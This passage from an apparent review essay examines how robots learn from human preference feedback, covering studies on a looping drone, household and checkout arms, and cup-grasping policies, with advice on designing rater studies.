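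Their learning method, REC (Reward Ensemble under Confidence), trains five reward networks and takes their disagreement into account. Each clip gets an average total μ and an uncertainty σ, and the predicted probability that the trainer prefers clip 1 is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the totals are 3 and 2. If each has an uncertainty of 0.5, the probability is 92 per cent. If each has an uncertainty of 2, it is only 64 per cent. The drone also gets extra reward for trying behaviour that the networks disagree about, and the program restarts the network that predicts new answers worst.

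The researchers first tested REC in simulation with a scripted trainer, which preferred whichever clip scored higher on the hand-written reward. The same reward measured the result:

| What the drone learned from | Average score, three runs | Standard deviation | Share of the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand-written reward itself | 432 | 191 | 100% |
| 1,000 scripted comparisons, REC | 382 | 81 | 88.4% |
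| 1,000 scripted comparisons, earlier method | 239 | 158 | 55.2% |

REC's lead of 143 points has a standard error of about 100, so three runs are too few to rule out chance. No person took part in this test. The 88.4 per cent measures how well REC recovers a prewritten reward, not whether people like the flying.

Next, the person who had designed the reward compared 1,000 pairs of simulated flights. The session took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including training. Since this person knew the task well, inexperience can't explain any disagreement between their judgements and the reward.

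| | Annotator preferred clip 1 | Annotator preferred clip 2 | Annotator declared a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward was higher for clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward was higher for clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Without the ties, the annotator and the reward agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7 per cent. Two judges who answered at random, each choosing clip 1 as often as these two did, would agree on 50.4 per cent. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

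κ = (0.607 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) = 0.21.

A scripted trainer using this reward would therefore give a different answer from the reward's author on 39 per cent of the pairs. In *B-Pref*, reversing 10 per cent of answers at random often spoiled the training. Merk and colleagues think the annotator was judging smoothness, timing and overall impression, which are hard to score one moment at a time. If so, the errors are not random, and more scripted answers would not average them out.

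But the true gap between the reward and the annotator's taste could be smaller than 39 per cent, because nobody measured how consistent her answers were. If an annotator repeats her answer to the same question only 70 per cent of the time, even a perfect description of her taste would match only about 82 per cent of her answers. The program also picked many of the pairs because its reward networks gave conflicting predictions for them, and those pairs were probably hard to judge.

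Some of the disagreement may also concern things the annotator couldn't see. A person watching a drone sees its path but not its motor commands, which the reward penalises when they are abrupt. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for large motor forces from their simulated robots for this reason. In such cases the reward may include something useful that a human judge would miss.

Merk and colleagues then used four policies from simulation to fly a real 220-gram drone. One had learned from the hand-written reward, two from scripted comparisons and one from the annotator's comparisons. All four flew continuous loops without further training. The drone also flew a vertical figure of eight learned from human comparisons alone.

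The ability to loop therefore carried over to hardware, regardless of who or what had judged the clips. Because all four policies could loop, the flights can't establish whether people prefer the way the drone trained by a person flew. To find out, the researchers would have needed people to compare the four without knowing which was which. They leave work with independent annotators for the future.

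### When the right movement depends on what is nearby

Unlike a drone performing loops in empty air, a robot arm in a kitchen has to account for what it is carrying and what is around it, as well as how it moves. It can safely carry a glass of water over a bare table, but not over a laptop. It should keep a carton of eggs low and a knife away from people.

In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) taught such preferences to two real robots, a PR2 for household chores and a Baxter for a grocery checkout. In coactive feedback, the robot proposes a movement and the user supplies a slightly better one, which doesn't have to be the best possible. The user can pick a better movement from a ranked list on a screen or correct one point along the path. On the Baxter, the user makes this correction by moving the arm by hand.

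The program scores a movement with a weighted sum of features, w · φ. After each piece of feedback it changes the weights by

φ(user's movement) − φ(robot's movement).

If height were the only feature, the robot might propose carrying the eggs 50 centimetres above the table, and the user might choose a path at 10 centimetres. The weight on height would then change by 10 − 50 = −40, so high paths would score worse than before.

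The program describes objects by six properties (heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic) so that the weights can depend on context. Each of the 36 ordered pairs of properties has its own four weights, which cover the distance between the objects and whether one is above the other. A correction about carrying a glass of water over a laptop therefore also affects how the robot carries a bowl of soup past a phone.

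Jain and colleagues had experts rate 3,400 movements from 1 to 5, and used the ratings only for testing. The table gives the rating of the movement each method ranked first, divided by the best rating available:

| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Planner with some hand-written preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Coactive feedback, average over 20 rounds | 0.89 | 0.85 |

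The hand-written rules hardly helped when the robot carried sharp objects or hot drinks near people. They scored 0.33 at the checkout and 0.40 in the household, compared with 0.31 and 0.36 for the planner with no preferences. A programmer could have written better rules with more effort, since "don't carry heavy things over fragile ones" is easy to state, but it is hard to think of every such rule before seeing the robot break it.

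Seven students from outside the project also trained the robots, five on the Baxter and two on the PR2. The Baxter users needed about five and a half minutes per task. On average they rated the movements they had taught 3.8 out of 5 and those the others had taught 3.6, though two of the five preferred the others' results. Jain and colleagues conclude that preferences varied only slightly between users. However, two users gave low ratings to a system trained on the experts' labels, which suggests that experts can't always judge on behalf of the people who will use the robot.

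### Finishing the task the wrong way

Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, started with a real robot arm that had learned from demonstrations to pick up a cup, pick up a bag of crisps and put a fork in a bowl. It often did so in ways the user disliked, putting its gripper inside the cup, squeezing the middle of the bag and holding the fork by its prongs. A test that checked only whether the cup and bag had left the table would have counted those attempts as successes.

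An ordinary reward model has to work out from the user's answers both what matters in a camera image and how much it matters. Collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. The researchers' method, RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning), uses the answers only to learn what matters:

1. A pretrained vision network turns each image into a list of numbers. The user ranks recordings, and training adjusts the network so that recordings she likes about equally get similar lists.
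2. The program scores a new attempt by how closely it matches a recording the user liked. It finds the match with optimal transport, the method that VOTP uses to spread labels from one clip to another.
3. The program uses these scores to rank 200 more sets of attempts, and the policy learns from those rankings.

The user then graded 15 attempts per task as good or bad:

| What the policy learned from | Cup | Fork | Crisps |
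|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Ordinary reward model, 20 human rankings | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Ordinary reward model, 60 human rankings | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| 100 human rankings, used directly | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Each figure comes from 15 attempts and has a standard error of up to 13 points, so the order of the last two rows is uncertain. RAPL's improvement over the starting policy is much clearer, at 40 points on average. With 20 human rankings, RAPL also did as well on average as training with 100.

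The end-user whose preferences the arm was learning gave the grades. She is the right judge if the aim is to please her, but she might have given higher grades to a robot she knew she had trained. The study doesn't report hiding from her which policy was running, or asking anyone else to grade the robot.

Tian and colleagues used a scripted trainer for their simulated tests. In one task, it ranked attempts with a formula that favoured keeping objects out of a forbidden zone and subtracted 2 points whenever an object came too close. RAPL learned this preference well. A program can therefore stand in for a careful person once somebody has decided what care means and how to measure it. On the real arm, the user didn't have to write a formula for holding a fork, because she could recognise a bad grip by looking at it.

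### Few people have rated arms as human-like

One user can decide how she wants her cup, but judging whether a movement looks human takes many raters, because the question is about people in general. Such studies are rare, according to Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026) in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*. They ran one of the larger ones. In Bristol, 22 people moved a simulated arm by tracing letters on a touchscreen, and the researchers trained a model on 3,142 of these recordings. In Paris, 21 other people watched the simulated arm write all 52 capital and lowercase letters and rated each from 0 (the original font) to 100 (human writing).

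The average rating was 71.5, and 81 per cent of ratings were above the midpoint. It is hard to know whether that is good, because the raters saw nothing to compare it with. The arm replaying a real person's recording might have scored 75 or 95, and the arm tracing the font might have scored 20 or 65. Raters judged both the finished letter and the motion, so a wobbly line could have made up for a mechanical movement.

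The raters all watched the same 52 movements, but their average scores ranged from 50 to 96. People evidently use such a scale very differently, which is a good reason to have them compare movements instead of scoring them.

Other recent studies asked people about real arms, but mostly about motion that engineers had designed:

- *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (2026) compared three ways for an arm to pull back when touched. The simplest, meant as a baseline, received the most votes for looking human-like and natural, by margins of one and two votes. It led by seven votes on feeling safe, but another reflex won on being appropriate, by one vote.
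- *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025) had an arm move a board-game piece in seven ways. The path was always the same and only the speeds and pauses changed, so any difference in the ratings had to come from timing. The researchers used both the physical arm and video.
- In *PrioriTouch* (2025), eight people let an arm wipe their arms and legs under two control methods, identified only by codes. Seven preferred the new method. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7 per cent of the time.

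The users in *Improving through Interaction* (2026) taught a real arm by showing it how they preferred to receive a marker, a cup or a spoon. The researchers ran the study partly because real people's preferences might not fit the weighted sum that their simulated users followed. This is closer to training a robot at home, but it concerns what each user likes, not whether the motion looks human.

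### What a convincing test would need

To test whether human judgements make an arm move more naturally, researchers could train one policy with people's preferences and another with a scripted trainer's, using the same task and the same number of answers. A recording of a person steering the arm would show how natural the hardware's movement can look. Raters should compare only successful attempts, because otherwise they may prefer an arm for completing the task rather than for moving naturally.

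The raters should be people who did not train the robot, because a trainer knows what she was trying to teach and may see it in the result even if it isn't there. The exception is a robot trained to suit one user's preferences, which only that user can judge. She should still rate the policies without knowing which one she trained.

Raters also shouldn't know which method produced which movement, and the order should be random. In the drone study, the annotator chose clip 1 in 56 per cent of the decisions, far more often than chance would explain if the program had ordered the clips at random. Randomising the order stops a habit like this from favouring one method.

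Several raters should judge the same pairs of movements, and each should see some pairs twice. Researchers can then use kappa to measure how well raters agree with one another and how consistent each rater is. If each rater is consistent but they disagree with one another, they have different preferences, and the average rating may not match any of them. If individual raters are inconsistent, the movements may be too similar to tell apart.

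Researchers can screen raters with a quiz when the questions have known answers. In *RobotArena ∞* (2025), where people judged which of two simulated robots performed better, raters had to get at least 8 of 10 known answers right before they could continue. But "which looks more natural?" has no known answer, so such a quiz would remove people with unusual tastes. Attention checks are safer for such questions. *Vision-Language System using Open-Source LLMs for Gestures in Medical Interpreter Robots* (2026) used them when 26 people rated a robot's gestures. The raters watched silent clips so that speech wouldn't affect their opinion of the movement.

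Silent clips leave out too much to judge an arm that will work beside people. Viewers can't hear the motors whine, and a movement that looks graceful on a screen may be alarming half a metre from someone's face. At least some of the raters should sit next to the physical arm. They should also answer separate questions about naturalness, safety and care, since the reflex that felt safest was not the one people thought most appropriate.

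The number of judgements needed depends on how strong a preference the researchers want to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, they need about 47 independent judgements if people prefer one condition 70 per cent of the time, and about 194 if they prefer it 60 per cent. Two hundred answers from one person, or about one training run, would not be independent. Twenty raters judging ten pairs each, with the pairs drawn from several runs, would be a reasonable start.

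### When asking people is a waste of time

Human ratings are not worth collecting for a task like putting a peg in a hole, because a sensor can easily check the result after every attempt. The ratings would take hours and add noise. On arm tasks with a clear outcome, switching between human and scripted labels usually changed success by only a few points. Behaviour that people dislike also often causes failures that can be measured without asking them. For example, an arm that grips carelessly will drop things, and enough trials will reveal this.

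This argument also applies to many questions of style. Once a user says that the gripper must not touch the inside of the cup, a camera and a short program can check for contact. The robot then needs no more ratings on that point, and engineers can run thousands of tests overnight.

This is a strong argument against asking people about everything, but it holds only if somebody already knows what to check. The trainers in Freeform Preference Learning judged toast on hygiene, which a test of whether the toast reached the plate would have missed. People are most useful at the beginning, when they can notice what the engineers forgot, and again after training, because a robot can follow a new rule in a way people dislike just as much. For example, an arm that mustn't touch the inside of a cup may learn to pinch it by the rim.
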